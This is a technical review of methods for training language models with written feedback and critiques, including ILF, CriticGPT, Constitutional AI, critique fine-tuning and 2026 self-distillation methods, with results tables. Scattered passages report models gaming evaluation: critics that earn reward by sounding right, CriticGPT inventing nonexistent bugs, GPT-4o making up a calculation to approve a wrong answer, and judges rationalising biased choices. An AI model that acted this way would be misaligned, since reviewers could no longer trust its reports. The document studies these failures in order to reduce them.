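FeedME also chose among the refinements. Human judges preferred its choice to a random refinement 56.0% of the time, with a standard error of 3 points. They preferred the longest refinement to a random one 65.0% of the time, presumably because most comments asked for more content. Choosing the longest would not help when a comment asks for something shorter, but the result shows that FeedME was a weak selector.

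Judges preferred a random refinement written with the comment to the original draft 63.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% for one written without it. That is a small gain for three minutes of an annotator's work. The difference was larger when annotators checked whether the new summary fixed the fault named in the comment. With the comment, 49.6% of summaries did, compared with 30.8% without it. Selecting a refinement instead of taking one at random raised the 49.6% to 57.4%. Overall preference seems to be an insensitive measure of what a comment achieves.

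Scheurer and colleagues then fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on different kinds of summary and tested the results on 698 new posts. The table shows how often judges preferred each method's summaries to the annotators' own, with ties counted as half. All the trained methods used 5,000 posts. The judges ranked different sets of summaries in the two evaluations, so the columns are not directly comparable.

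| Method | First evaluation | Second evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| FeedME, no further training | 22.5% | not included |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FeedME's drafts | 27.3% | not included |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on human summaries | 28.9% | 35.4% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on refinements (ILF) | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| Best of 64 FeedME summaries, chosen by a reward model | higher than ILF | 45.1% |
| Best of 64 ILF summaries, chosen by a reward model | not included | 50.8% |

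The 2023 paper's conclusion that ILF outperforms fine-tuning on human summaries is too strong for these figures. The standard errors are about 1.7 points, so a lead of 2.4 points could be due to chance, and the lead in the second evaluation was only 0.6 points. It is still surprising that fine-tuning on refinements worked as well as fine-tuning on human summaries, since judges preferred the human summaries to the drafts 83.2% of the time, compared with 69.1% for the selected refinements.

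A likely reason is that refinements are easier for the model to learn. The original GPT-3 had an average loss of 1.37 on refinements (a perplexity of about 3.9) and 1.61 on human summaries (about 5.0). Even so, ILF changed the model more than training on human summaries did. On sampled texts of 64 tokens, the KL divergence from the original GPT-3 was 1.10 after training on refinements and 0.55 after training on human summaries. This surprised the researchers, who suggest that the larger change may partly explain the larger gains.

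GPT-3 fine-tuned on FeedME's unrefined drafts, with no comments involved, beat FeedME by 4.8 points. Fine-tuning on refined drafts added another 4.0 points, but it is unknown how much of that came from the comments, because FeedME can improve a draft somewhat without a comment and the team didn't fine-tune a model on refinements of that kind.

ILF with a reward model roughly matched the annotators, at 50.8%. This method uses comments plus 5,000 choices, which trained the reward model, and the model writes 64 summaries for every one it delivers. The reward model accounts for most of the result, since it reached 45.1% with FeedME's summaries alone. ILF appears to add 5.7 points, though here too fine-tuning on plain drafts might have produced some of that gain.

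Results improved steadily with more data. With 100 comments, ILF scored 19.6%, the same as fine-tuning on drafts and slightly below FeedME. Scheurer and colleagues had reported 51.0% with 100 comments in 2022, but under much easier conditions. That study compared the model's summaries with ones written by Reddit users, which the 2023 annotators' summaries beat 72% of the time. The researchers also wrote the comments, and one of them judged the final summaries. The earlier result is therefore weak evidence that 100 comments are enough.

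Repeating the loop brought mixed results. Each round used 100 new comments on the latest model's drafts. After three rounds of continued fine-tuning, the model was about as good as one trained once on 300 first-round refinements, with a win rate of 50.9% against it. But when the team pooled the refinements from all three rounds and fine-tuned the original GPT-3 on them, the win rate was 55.6%. They suspect that continued fine-tuning made the model forget what it had learned in earlier rounds.

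Collecting the data and running the human evaluations cost $40,000. On a sample of ten posts, pairs of annotators agreed on the better summary 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This disagreement adds noise to both the reward model's training data and the evaluations, which rely on similar judgements.

### Results on code

Programs are a cleaner test, because a computer can check whether a refinement works. *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2023) applied ILF to CodeGen-Mono, an open model with 6.1 billion parameters. The tasks came from MBPP, a set of 974 beginners' Python tasks with three tests each. The model wrote 30 programs per task, and on about a third of the tasks none worked. Annotators took one failed program for such a task, wrote a comment on it and repaired it.

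One task was to add up the three smallest positive numbers in a list. The model's program sorted the list and added the first three numbers, which gives the wrong answer if the list contains negative numbers. The annotator commented that the code must ignore negatives and zero, and the corrected program had one extra line to filter them out.

With one worked example in its prompt, CodeGen-Mono could make little use of written comments. Given ten attempts at each program, it repaired 13.8% of the programs. This fell to 4.0% when each program came with a comment about a different task, so the model was making some use of what the comments said. Fine-tuning on 44 human repairs raised the success rate of a single attempt from 2% to 19%. The fine-tuned model found at least one working repair for 61% of 128 further tasks, which gave 78 training examples.

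Training on those 78 programs raised the original model's success rate on 100 test tasks from 26% to 36%. Training on MBPP's solutions to the same tasks gave 22%, and training on the annotators' repairs gave 33%. With 100 test tasks, the difference between 36% and 33% means little. MBPP's solutions may have done badly because more of them had very high perplexity under the original model, the same explanation as for the summaries. When an InstructGPT model wrote both the comments and the repairs, the best result was 25%.

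Writing a comment and a repair for one sample took an average of 27 minutes and cost $23. If annotators are writing repairs anyway, these results give little reason not to train on the repairs directly. ILF is more attractive if a model can already act on comments, or can learn to from a few dozen repairs, because people then only have to write comments. The trained model succeeded less often when a comment covered several bugs, and Chen and colleagues suggest splitting such comments into steps.

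### How well do newer models act on comments?

Models have become much better at using feedback to revise their answers since GPT-3. *RefineBench* (2025) tested revision on 1,000 problems from 11 fields. Most models gained little from five rounds of revising without feedback, but improved markedly when they received it. The ability to use feedback, which ILF depends on, is therefore more common than the ability to improve an answer without help.

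Models still do not make full use of written feedback. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten attempts at each question. GPT-4.1 mini had the correct answer and sometimes a full solution, and after each wrong attempt it explained the mistake without revealing the answer. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, Llama-4-Maverick reached 73.3%, 26.7 points higher than when it was told only that its answer was wrong.

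Yet every model levelled off below the score it would have reached by using all the sound feedback. On AIME, even the best models fell 15 to 25 points short. Jiang and colleagues had another model classify the errors that Claude 3.7 still made after ten attempts on four of the tests. Depending on the test, that model attributed 63% to 100% of the errors to a failure to use clear and correct feedback, and human checkers agreed with 96% of its classifications. Discarding answers that a model had already tried helped, but didn't close the gap. The researchers found no link between the gap and a model's confidence, its familiarity with the subject or the number of reasoning steps. They tested models from early 2025 and before, so the gap may have narrowed since.

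Comments from real users are harder to learn from, partly because many apply only to the person who wrote them. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, a developer wouldn't want to make every pasta recipe vegan. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to filter out such comments, which left 47.9% of the total. With the remaining comments, Gemini 3 Flash resolved the user's complaint 89% of the time, compared with 70% without them. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 53% and 26%. These success rates are approximate because the model that judged the results agreed only weakly with a human checker. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.24, compared with 0.81 on the planted errors.

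The same study found that a model comparing revisions often failed to choose the corrected one when it could not see the comment. Gemini 3.1 Pro compared pairs of revisions by Gemini 3 Flash in which only the one written with the comment had fixed the fault. It preferred the corrected version in 54.6% of cases with planted errors and 34% of cases from real users. A developer who selected training examples this way would discard many of the corrections that the comments had made possible. ILF reduces this risk by showing the comment to the model that selects the refinement.

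## How are models trained to write critiques and act on them?

People write critiques slowly and miss many errors, especially in technical answers. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) asked contractors with a median of five years' Python experience to review short pieces of model-written code. Each review took about 50 minutes, yet the contractors caught far fewer planted bugs than a model did. A model also writes a critique in seconds, so researchers have trained models to write them.

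Developers use these critiques in three ways. They show the critiques to people who judge answers, to help them notice more faults. They have a model revise an answer using a critique, as ILF does with human comments. They also train models to write critiques because this seems to make the models better at answering questions. In each case, a critique can sound right but be wrong, so it matters how the researchers checked it.

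### Helping people find faults

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models by supervised fine-tuning on examples written by hired labellers. Each model learned to answer questions about a passage (for example, to summarize a story's setting), predict whether an answer has a fault, state the fault, and revise the answer. In one example, the answer places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that it should mention that the setting is a video game.

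Labellers then looked for faults in summaries of long passages, either alone or with eight of the model's critiques. With the critiques, they found about 50% more faults in hardly any more time, although the largest increase was in minor faults. They criticised 78% of the model's own summaries, compared with 54% when they worked alone, and gave those summaries an average rating of 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6.

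The labellers edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted, so they may have accepted false ones. To check this, the team had people write misleading summaries and record the flaw they hid in each. Labellers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without it. The writers of these summaries judged 71% of the critiques valid when labellers had help and 73% when they didn't. With help, labellers found more of the real flaws and were about as accurate, but more than a quarter of their critiques were judged invalid either way.

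A model may also recognise a bad answer without stating what is wrong with it. Saunders and colleagues measured this by having a model write two answers to a question, then choosing between them in two ways. In the first, they took the answer that the model rated less likely to contain a fault. In the second, the model criticised both answers, a person assessed how serious the criticisms were, and they took the answer with the less serious ones. On summaries, the model's ratings led to better choices, even though a person had assessed the critiques, and the gap was no smaller in larger models. The researchers concluded that the models had relevant knowledge that they didn't express in critiques.

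This gap went the other way for six-digit addition and multiple-choice reading questions. A rating can also rest on cues such as writing style, which may predict a poor answer without being a fault that anyone could point out.

### CriticGPT

CriticGPT is a GPT-4-family model that OpenAI trained to critique code. McAleese and colleagues used the usual RLHF procedure, except that contractors rated critiques instead of answers. But a contractor who can't find the bug in a program can't easily tell a good critique of the program from a bad one.

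The contractors therefore planted bugs themselves. They edited code that ChatGPT had written to add a subtle bug, then described the bug as if they had caught it in a code review. They were also told to run an existing critic on the edited code and check that it missed the bug at least once in three attempts. Then they ranked three model-written critiques together with their own description. Contractors agreed with one another more often when they had a known bug to refer to, and critics trained without planted bugs did much worse in an automated evaluation.

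On planted bugs, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. On bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself and that a contractor had previously noticed, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The 63% figure is probably the better estimate for ordinary use, because the planted bugs resembled the training data.

CriticGPT reported fewer nonexistent bugs than ChatGPT, but many more than people did. In one example, a program was supposed to open files only inside a certain folder. CriticGPT correctly pointed out that checking the start of the file's path is insecure, because another folder's name could start the same way. But it also criticized the program for opening files only for reading, although nobody had asked for any other mode.

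A long list of complaints is more likely to include the real bug, and also more likely to include a false one. McAleese and colleagues made this trade-off adjustable with a search that generates 28 candidate critiques and keeps the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + bonus × number of passages criticised

With a larger bonus, the critic finds more real bugs but also invents more. The researchers don't know which setting would be best for training a model, because finding out would require a separate round of data collection and training for each setting. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques found about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and included fewer invented ones, so people are still useful for filtering those out.

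The team also ran CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which weren't about code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second contractor read the critique and reviewed the answer. In 24% of these cases, the second contractor found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Second contractors who saw no critique lowered the rating that much only 6% of the time. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and a persuasive critique may lead a reviewer to see a fault that isn't there. They suggest that the original ratings missed a fair number of faults, although about three quarters of CriticGPT's warnings didn't lead the reviewer to a serious one.

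One experiment tested whether critiques helped contractors judge code correctly. Contractors saw two solutions to a programming contest problem and had 20 minutes to pick the one that passed the tests, without running any code. Critiques from an early version of the critic gave them no significant help. The researchers suspect that they used too little compute for the critiques, since a model needed many attempts to solve these problems and the critic got only one attempt at each solution. They also assumed, without testing it, that a model trained on ratings made with a critic's help would write better code.

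### Critique and revision in Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used critiques to make a model less harmful, with 16 written principles in place of human labels for harmfulness. They started with a model that had been trained with RLHF to be helpful but also complied with harmful requests.

In their example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The developers then ask the model to identify ways in which its reply is harmful, unethical or illegal, and it writes that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. Next, they ask it to rewrite the reply without the harmful content, and the new version advises against the hacking. The developers keep the question and the new reply and discard everything in between. This method is close to ILF, except that the model also writes the comments.

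The refined reply has the same format as the original, so the model can criticise and revise it again. Bai and colleagues did this four times for each of 182,831 prompts and drew a principle at random each time. They then fine-tuned a base model on all the refinements and on ordinary helpful answers to other prompts. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, with a model instead of people choosing between answers.

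A reward model trained on human choices gave the replies a higher harmlessness score after every round, but a lower helpfulness score. Judging from a reading of the replies, the first round removed most of the harmful content. In conversations with crowdworkers, the fine-tuned model was less harmful and less helpful than the helpful model the researchers had started with.

The critiques may not have contributed much. When Bai and colleagues asked for a rewrite without a critique, small models did worse, but there was no noticeable difference for large models. Although the largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, its rewrites were generally less harmful. A critique adds little because the instruction to remove harmful content already specifies what to fix. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques mainly because they might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

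Saunders and colleagues found a similar result with summaries, where the instruction didn't reveal the fault. Refinements based on a critique were better than direct refinements only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it rated most helpful. Generating several direct refinements and picking the best seemed to work at least as well.

### Learning to criticise instead of to imitate

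Critique fine-tuning puts the critique in the place that the model answer has in ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, gave a base model a question x and an answer y that might be wrong, and trained it to predict a critique c. The loss is

−log π(c|x,y)

and it covers only the critique's tokens. When using the trained model, the developer simply asks it a question, and it answers without writing a critique.

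The 50,000 questions and answers came from WebInstruct, a dataset drawn from educational websites, about 65% of it mathematics. GPT-4o wrote a critique of each answer and ended it with a verdict, judging about 56% of the answers correct. For example, it corrected an answer about cell division that named mitosis, rather than meiosis, as the process that produces eggs and sperm.

The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests for three base models with 7 billion parameters.

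| Training | DeepSeek-Math | Qwen2.5 | Qwen2.5-Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 20.3% | 37.4% | 37.8% |
| Fine-tuning on the original answers | 16.1% | 20.2% | 35.1% |
| Fine-tuning on answers GPT-4o judged correct | 21.8% | 38.2% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning on GPT-4o's own answers | 24.0% | 36.8% | 50.4% |
| Fine-tuning on GPT-4o's critiques | 27.5% | 48.6% | 57.1% |

Longer training texts don't fully explain the advantage. With critiques about as long as ordinary answers, Qwen2.5-Math still reached 55.2%. Training on critiques from the weaker GPT-4o-mini gave 52.0%, slightly more than training on GPT-4o's answers. The averages are a little unreliable because one of the six tests, AIME 2024, has only 30 questions. Wang and colleagues also picked the best version of each model by its score on 500 problems from MATH, another of the six tests.

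Wang and colleagues think that criticising an answer makes a model analyse the problem more deeply. Another possibility is that critique training avoids harm done by imitation. Fine-tuning on the original answers, more than half of which were wrong, nearly halved Qwen2.5's accuracy, and even GPT-4o's answers left it slightly below the base model. A model trained to write critiques doesn't have to copy another model's way of solving problems, so it may keep more of its own. This would also explain why adding 50,000 good solutions from another dataset to the critiques lowered the average from 57.1% to 54.8%.

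The critiques don't have to be very accurate for this to work. The researchers inspected 50 of them and found errors in about 20%. In one case GPT-4o approved a wrong solution to a quadratic equation and made up a calculation to justify it.

### Reward models that write critiques

An ordinary reward model scores an answer without first writing out any reasoning. Some newer ones write a critique first, then use it when scoring the answer. *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, a 2024 paper by Ankner and colleagues, describes an early example.

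Bai and colleagues had already found evidence that this might help. They tested models on 438 pairs of responses that differed in helpfulness, honesty or harmlessness. The larger models picked the better response significantly more often when they wrote out their reasoning before choosing. Averaging over five samples of reasoning helped a little more.

Writing a critique doesn't necessarily remove a model judge's biases. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, reviews evidence that model judges favour longer answers, answers that come first, and answers from their own model family. A judge with such a bias may write a critique that merely justifies its biased choice.

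### Rewarding a critique for the revision it leads to

A critic trained on people's ratings can earn reward by sounding right. Researchers can avoid this by having another model revise the answer using the critique, and rewarding the critic when the new answer is better. In *RL4F*, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2023) trained a critic on written critiques and then with PPO, while GPT-3, which was kept fixed, revised its own answers. The PPO stage needs only questions with known answers, which are usually more plentiful than written critiques.

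In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to programming. Both their critic and the model that wrote the programs started as Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Useful critiques were rare at first, so they began with supervised fine-tuning. They ran each program on its tests, showed the model the results and had it write a critique. They then trained the critic to write the same critique without seeing the results.

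Next came reinforcement learning with GRPO. The critic writes a group of critiques of one program, and the other model revises the program once for each of them. Critique i gets a reward R_i of 1 if the revised program passes every test and 0 if it doesn't. GRPO then compares the reward with the rest of the group:

A_i = (R_i − μ)/σ

Here μ is the group's average reward and σ its standard deviation. If one critique out of four leads to a working program, it gets a value of 1.73 and the others get −0.58, so training makes critiques like the successful one more likely. If all four fail, the critic learns nothing from that program.

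The table shows results on CodeContests, a set of hard contest problems, after one round of revision unless stated otherwise. Figures are percentages of all problems. "Fixed" means a wrong program became correct, and "broken" means the reverse.

| What guided the revision | Solved | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 7.88 | – | – |
| Test results without a critique | 8.97 | 2.42 | 1.33 |
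| Critique by untrained Qwen | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
| Critique by untrained Qwen, with test results | 11.76 | 3.88 | 0.00 |
| Critique by GPT-4o | 10.67 | 4.85 | 2.06 |
| Critic after fine-tuning only | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 |
| Critic after reinforcement learning | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |
| The same critic, five rounds | 16.24 | 9.21 | 0.85 |

After reinforcement learning, the critic did as well without test results as the untrained model did with them. Much of the improvement came from revisions breaking fewer programs that were already correct, 11% compared with 38% when the critic had only been fine-tuned. Fine-tuning alone had made the critic better at telling correct programs from wrong ones, but its critiques led to no more solved problems than the untrained model's. Saunders and colleagues found a similar gap between recognising a fault and stating it usefully.

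The critic also helped a stronger model, GPT-4o, raising its success rate on CodeContests from 20.61% to 23.03%. On LiveCodeBench, a set of more recent problems, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 32.32% to 33.39% with the trained critic, but to 35.36% with critiques from Qwen without this training, so the training doesn't transfer reliably. The critic judged answers correctly 64.3% of the time on JudgeBench, which covers general knowledge and reasoning as well as code, compared with 50% for guessing.

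This reward depends on whether the revised program passes the tests, so a critic can't earn it just by sounding right. But a critique with a mistaken explanation still earns full reward if the revised program works. The revised programs were also less similar to the originals than under self-critique (0.31 on average, compared with 0.48), so some of the benefit may come from making the other model start again, whatever fault the critique names. A critic that only judged programs right or wrong would be a useful comparison. Training also requires tests or known answers, which many tasks, such as writing an essay, don't have.

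### Does self-critique help without outside information?

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, found that a model's answers may get worse when it repeatedly criticises and revises them without outside feedback. The later experiments mostly support this. Qwen without further training solved an average of 38.75% of problems across three programming benchmarks at the first attempt, 39.45% after one round of self-critique and 38.30% after five.

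Xie and colleagues use a simple model that shows why invented faults matter so much here. Let p be the share of answers that are correct, a the chance that a correct answer stays correct in a round of revision, and b the chance that a wrong answer becomes correct. After one round the share is

p·a + (1 − p)·b

and after many rounds it settles at b/(1 − a + b), wherever it started. The CodeContests figures for untrained Qwen give a = 0.77 and b = 0.025, so the share should level off at about 10%. After five rounds it was actually 9.2%. For the critic trained by reinforcement learning, a = 0.89 and b = 0.051, which gives a limit of about 32%. The formula predicts 22% after five rounds, and the real figure was 16.2%, presumably because the problems that remain unsolved are the harder ones.

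Training on critiques doesn't solve the problem either. Wang and colleagues had their fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math check its own answers and try again when it found a mistake. On MATH, at the same low sampling temperature, it scored 78.8% when it answered directly and 77.2% or 77.9% with two forms of self-critique. Self-critique scored higher only on one other test at the highest temperature, by half a point or less. On a question about how many ways there are to pair one of four bowls with one of four glasses, the model approved its own wrong answer of 1 in one attempt and rejected its own correct answer of 16 in another.

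These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier that didn't reason at length before answering. Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI's o1, which does reason at length, has made self-correction look promising again, so current models may gain more from checking their own work.

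## How is language feedback used in reinforcement learning?

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a model one number for a whole answer. If a 60-line program fails its tests because of one wrong comparison, every token in it gets the same penalty, including those in the 59 correct lines. The error message would help locate the fault, but the algorithm doesn't use it. With GRPO, the model learns nothing from a question if every attempt at it fails.

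Several methods from 2026 use language feedback by making one model both student and teacher. The student's prompt contains only the question, while the teacher's also contains feedback, which usually makes its answers more accurate. Training moves the student towards the teacher so that the model does better without feedback. ILF, a supervised predecessor, similarly trains a model to imitate the best refinements, but the newer methods also learn from failed answers.

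### Scoring an answer again with the feedback in view

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, from January 2026, describes a method called self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO). The student writes several answers to a question, and a program checks them. The teacher's prompt contains the question and an instruction to solve it correctly. If one of the student's answers was right, the prompt also includes that answer. Otherwise, it includes the error message from the failed attempt.

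The teacher doesn't write a new answer. The algorithm only computes the probabilities that the teacher would give to each next token of the student's original answer, and compares them with the student's own. The loss is

Σ_t KL(π(·|x, y_<t) ‖ π(·|x, f, y_<t))

where x is the question, f the feedback and y_<t the part of the answer before token t. The algorithm treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed, so the student moves towards the teacher and not the other way round. This amounts to reinforcement learning in which each possible token v at position t has its own reward, or advantage:

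A_t(v) = log [π(v|x, f, y_<t) / π(v|x, y_<t)]

The advantage is positive if the feedback makes the token more likely and negative if it makes it less likely.

Suppose the student has to write a function that returns the average of a list, and writes this:

```
def mean(xs):
    return sum(xs) / len(xs)
```

When a test calls the function with an empty list, the program reports a division by zero and the input that caused it. The table gives made-up probabilities for four tokens in the second line.

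| Token | Student | Teacher | Advantage | Main alternative (student → teacher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `return` | 90% | 20% | −1.50 | `if` (8% → 78%) |
| `sum` | 95% | 94% | −0.01 | – |
| `/` | 98% | 97% | −0.01 | – |
| `len` | 97% | 70% | −0.33 | `max` (2% → 29%) |

With the message in its prompt, the model would probably start by checking for an empty list, so `return` has a large negative advantage and `if` has an advantage of +2.28. At `len`, it is too late for that check, but `max(len(xs), 1)` would still avoid the error. The probabilities of `sum` and `/` hardly change, since these tokens don't cause the error.

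A gradient step of size 1 on the student's raw scores for the first of these tokens would lower `return` from 90% to 84% and raise `if` from 8% to 13%. The same step at `len` would raise `max` only from 2% to 2.2%, because the loss weights each alternative by the student's own probability of choosing it. Alternatives that the student almost never chooses therefore become more likely only slowly at first.

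GRPO treats the same answer much more crudely. If one attempt out of four passes the tests, each token of this failed program gets an advantage of −0.25, including `sum`. (This version of GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation.)

Because the teacher shares the student's parameters, it changes during training, which can make the process unstable. In one comparison on programming problems, accuracy with an unrestrained teacher peaked at 36.1%, and training eventually diverged. Accuracy reached 48.8% with a teacher frozen at the start and about 50% with one that changed slowly. The method also used a symmetric version of the KL divergence and compared only the student's 100 most likely tokens at each position, with one extra term for the rest. It adds little computing time, because scoring an existing answer is much faster than writing one.

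### Results for SDPO

The main test used Qwen3-8B and 131 contest problems from LiveCodeBench. All the feedback came from a program (runtime errors and failed tests) or from the model's own correct answers. Accuracy rose from 27.9% to 48.8% with SDPO and to 41.2% with GRPO, and SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers. Training used half of the tests for these problems and the evaluation used all of them, so the scores don't measure how well the model would do on new problems. The comparison with GRPO is still fair, because both methods trained on the problems used in the evaluation.

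SDPO beats GRPO partly because it uses more information and partly because it gives each token its own advantage. When the advantages were averaged over each answer, so that every token got the same value, SDPO still beat GRPO, but by a smaller margin.

SDPO benefited more from the model's own correct answers than from the program's output, including error messages. By the 60th training step, it had reached 39.9% accuracy using only the program's output, 42.6% using only the correct answers, and 48.3% using both. Adding the failed attempt to the teacher's prompt lowered accuracy to 44.5%, because the teacher tended to repeat that attempt. This also made the student's output much less varied.

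On science questions and tool use, SDPO had no error messages to learn from, only the student's correct answers to the same question. Across five tasks and two models, SDPO's average accuracy was 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for GRPO, although GRPO did better on biology with both models. SDPO's answers were also less than a third as long as GRPO's on average. In one chemistry example, the GRPO model's response used 5,549 tokens, included a remark that it was going in circles, and reached the wrong answer, while the SDPO model's response reached the right answer in 764 tokens.

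The method depends on how well the model can already use feedback. Its lead over GRPO grew with model size, and it did worse than GRPO on the small Qwen2.5-1.5B. Combining the two sets of advantages helped the smallest Qwen3 model but slightly hurt the larger ones.

A model can also learn from feedback on a problem it has never solved. In a test on nine very hard problems, SDPO updated the model on one problem at a time. It found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of cases, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling from the original model and 35.6% for keeping the feedback in the prompt without training. The teacher could rarely solve these problems at the start, so a teacher can apparently improve the student's answers without having the solution.

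### Learning from the second attempt

Human comments are usually available during training but not when someone uses the model. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures how well a model answers on its first attempt after training with two attempts per question. During training, the model answers a question, receives a critique, and writes a revised answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts mostly teaches the model to revise well when it has a critique, and hardly improves its first attempt.

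To change the first attempt, Song and colleagues train the model to give the revised answer directly to the original question. They add this objective to ordinary reinforcement learning:

E[A(y′) · π(y′|x) / π_ref(y′)]

A(y′) is the reward of the revised answer minus a baseline, and π_ref is a reference distribution. Both choices matter a good deal.

GRPO would normally use the average reward of the revised answers as its baseline. Suppose one first attempt out of four is right and, thanks to the critiques, all the revised answers are. Each revised answer then scores the average, so its advantage A is zero and the model learns nothing from it. Song and colleagues instead subtract the average reward of the first attempts, here 0.25, which gives each revised answer an advantage of 0.75. A revised answer that is still wrong would get −0.25, so the model learns to avoid it. ILF-style training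 on correct revisions alone ignores such failures, and it did worse in their experiments.

In theory, the reference should be the distribution that produced the revised answer, π(y′|x, y, c), because the ratio is then an exact importance-sampling correction. But the ratio is a product over all the tokens. If each token of a 200-token answer is 5% less likely without the critique, the ratio is about 0.00004, and a few answers with unusually large ratios dominate the update. Song and colleagues instead use the model's current probability without the critique, held fixed, as the reference. This makes the ratio 1 and the update A(y′) · ∇log π(y′|x). The update is biased, but training was more stable and results were better than with the exact correction or versions that limit the ratio.

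Their other method trains the model to predict the critique, by adding a multiple of the loss −log π(c|x,y) to the ordinary reinforcement learning loss. It's not obvious why this should improve the answers. They argue that when only a small share ε of attempts succeed, a model needs on the order of 1/ε attempts to estimate even one component of the reward's gradient, whereas it gets a critique on every failure. Their analysis assumes that the model's answers don't change during early training. It shows that predicting critiques changes the model's internal representations, but it doesn't show that predicting them raises the reward.

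In these experiments, Qwen3-235B generated the feedback and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was the student. The table shows first-attempt results after training. The first four rows show the percentage correct, and the last two show model judges' ratings out of 10.

| Task | Before | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts | Learning from revisions | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
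| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500 (trained on DeepMath) | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

The gains are very large on two of the three logic puzzles and modest on mathematics. Some of the benefit may come from the critic's size, since critiques from a model about 30 times larger than the student can contain much of the solution. The student trained with GRPO received no critiques in the one-attempt runs. In the two-attempt runs it received the same critiques, but only in its prompt, and gained little from them.

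The researchers also compared full critiques with bare labels, which Luo and colleagues had not done. They replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the previous answer was correct. When the model learned from its revisions, full critiques led to clearly better first attempts than the labels did on both Knights and Knaves and MATH500. This is more direct evidence that language helps than the template comparison in chain of hindsight, though the critiques came from a strong model rather than a person.

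Learning to predict critiques also made self-critique more useful. The trained model improved more than models trained on rewards alone when it criticised and revised its own answers for up to five rounds. Most of the improvement came in the first few rounds.

### Training the teacher as well

SDPO does not train the teacher to use feedback. As the student learns the easy corrections, the feedback changes the model's probabilities less and less, and the student has less to learn from. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (Li, Nijkamp and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with variational policy distillation (VPD), which alternates between training the teacher and training the student.

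They start from the optimum of the reward-minus-KL objective, π*, which nobody can compute directly. A teacher that sees feedback, q(y|x,c), should be able to approximate it better than a student that doesn't. VPD therefore alternates between the two steps of an expectation-maximisation algorithm, a standard way to fit a model with an intermediate distribution that has to be estimated too:

- The E-step brings the teacher closer to π* by reducing KL(q ‖ π*).
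- The M-step brings the student closer to the teacher by reducing KL(π ‖ q), token by token, on answers that the student wrote. This is the SDPO loss with a better teacher.

For the E-step, Li and colleagues reuse the student's answers, which a program has already marked right or wrong. They give each answer the score

s(y) = β log [q(y|x,c) / π(y|x)]

which is β times the sum of the answer's SDPO advantages. The loss is −log σ(s − δ) for a correct answer and −log σ(δ − s) for a wrong one, where δ is halfway between the average scores of correct and wrong answers. The teacher thus learns to use feedback in a way that raises the probability of correct answers and lowers that of wrong ones. DPO's paired loss doesn't fit here, because each answer comes with its own feedback and the two answers in a pair would have different prompts.

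Teacher and student again share one set of parameters, and the student's current probabilities serve as the reference, which keeps the teacher from moving too far from the student. One E-step for every five M-steps worked best. With Qwen3-1.7B on science questions, this schedule scored 74.3%, compared with 70.2% for one E-step per M-step and 69.3% for one per ten M-steps. Training took 30% to 55% longer than with SDPO.

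| Task and model | Before | GRPO | SDPO | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-8B | 28.1% | 45.6% | 47.3% | 49.6% |
| Science, Qwen3-1.7B | 43.6% | 69.8% | 66.3% | 74.3% |
| Science, Qwen3-8B | 47.9% | 73.1% | 74.4% | 77.2% |
| Science, OLMo3-7B | 27.7% | 65.7% | 66.1% | 70.8% |

The feedback for the programming problems came from running the code. For the science questions, the feedback was a correct answer from the same model, as in SDPO's own tests. When Li and colleagues had the model criticise its failed answers instead, VPD did about as well, scoring 72.0% with Qwen3-1.7B and 78.1% with Qwen3-8B.

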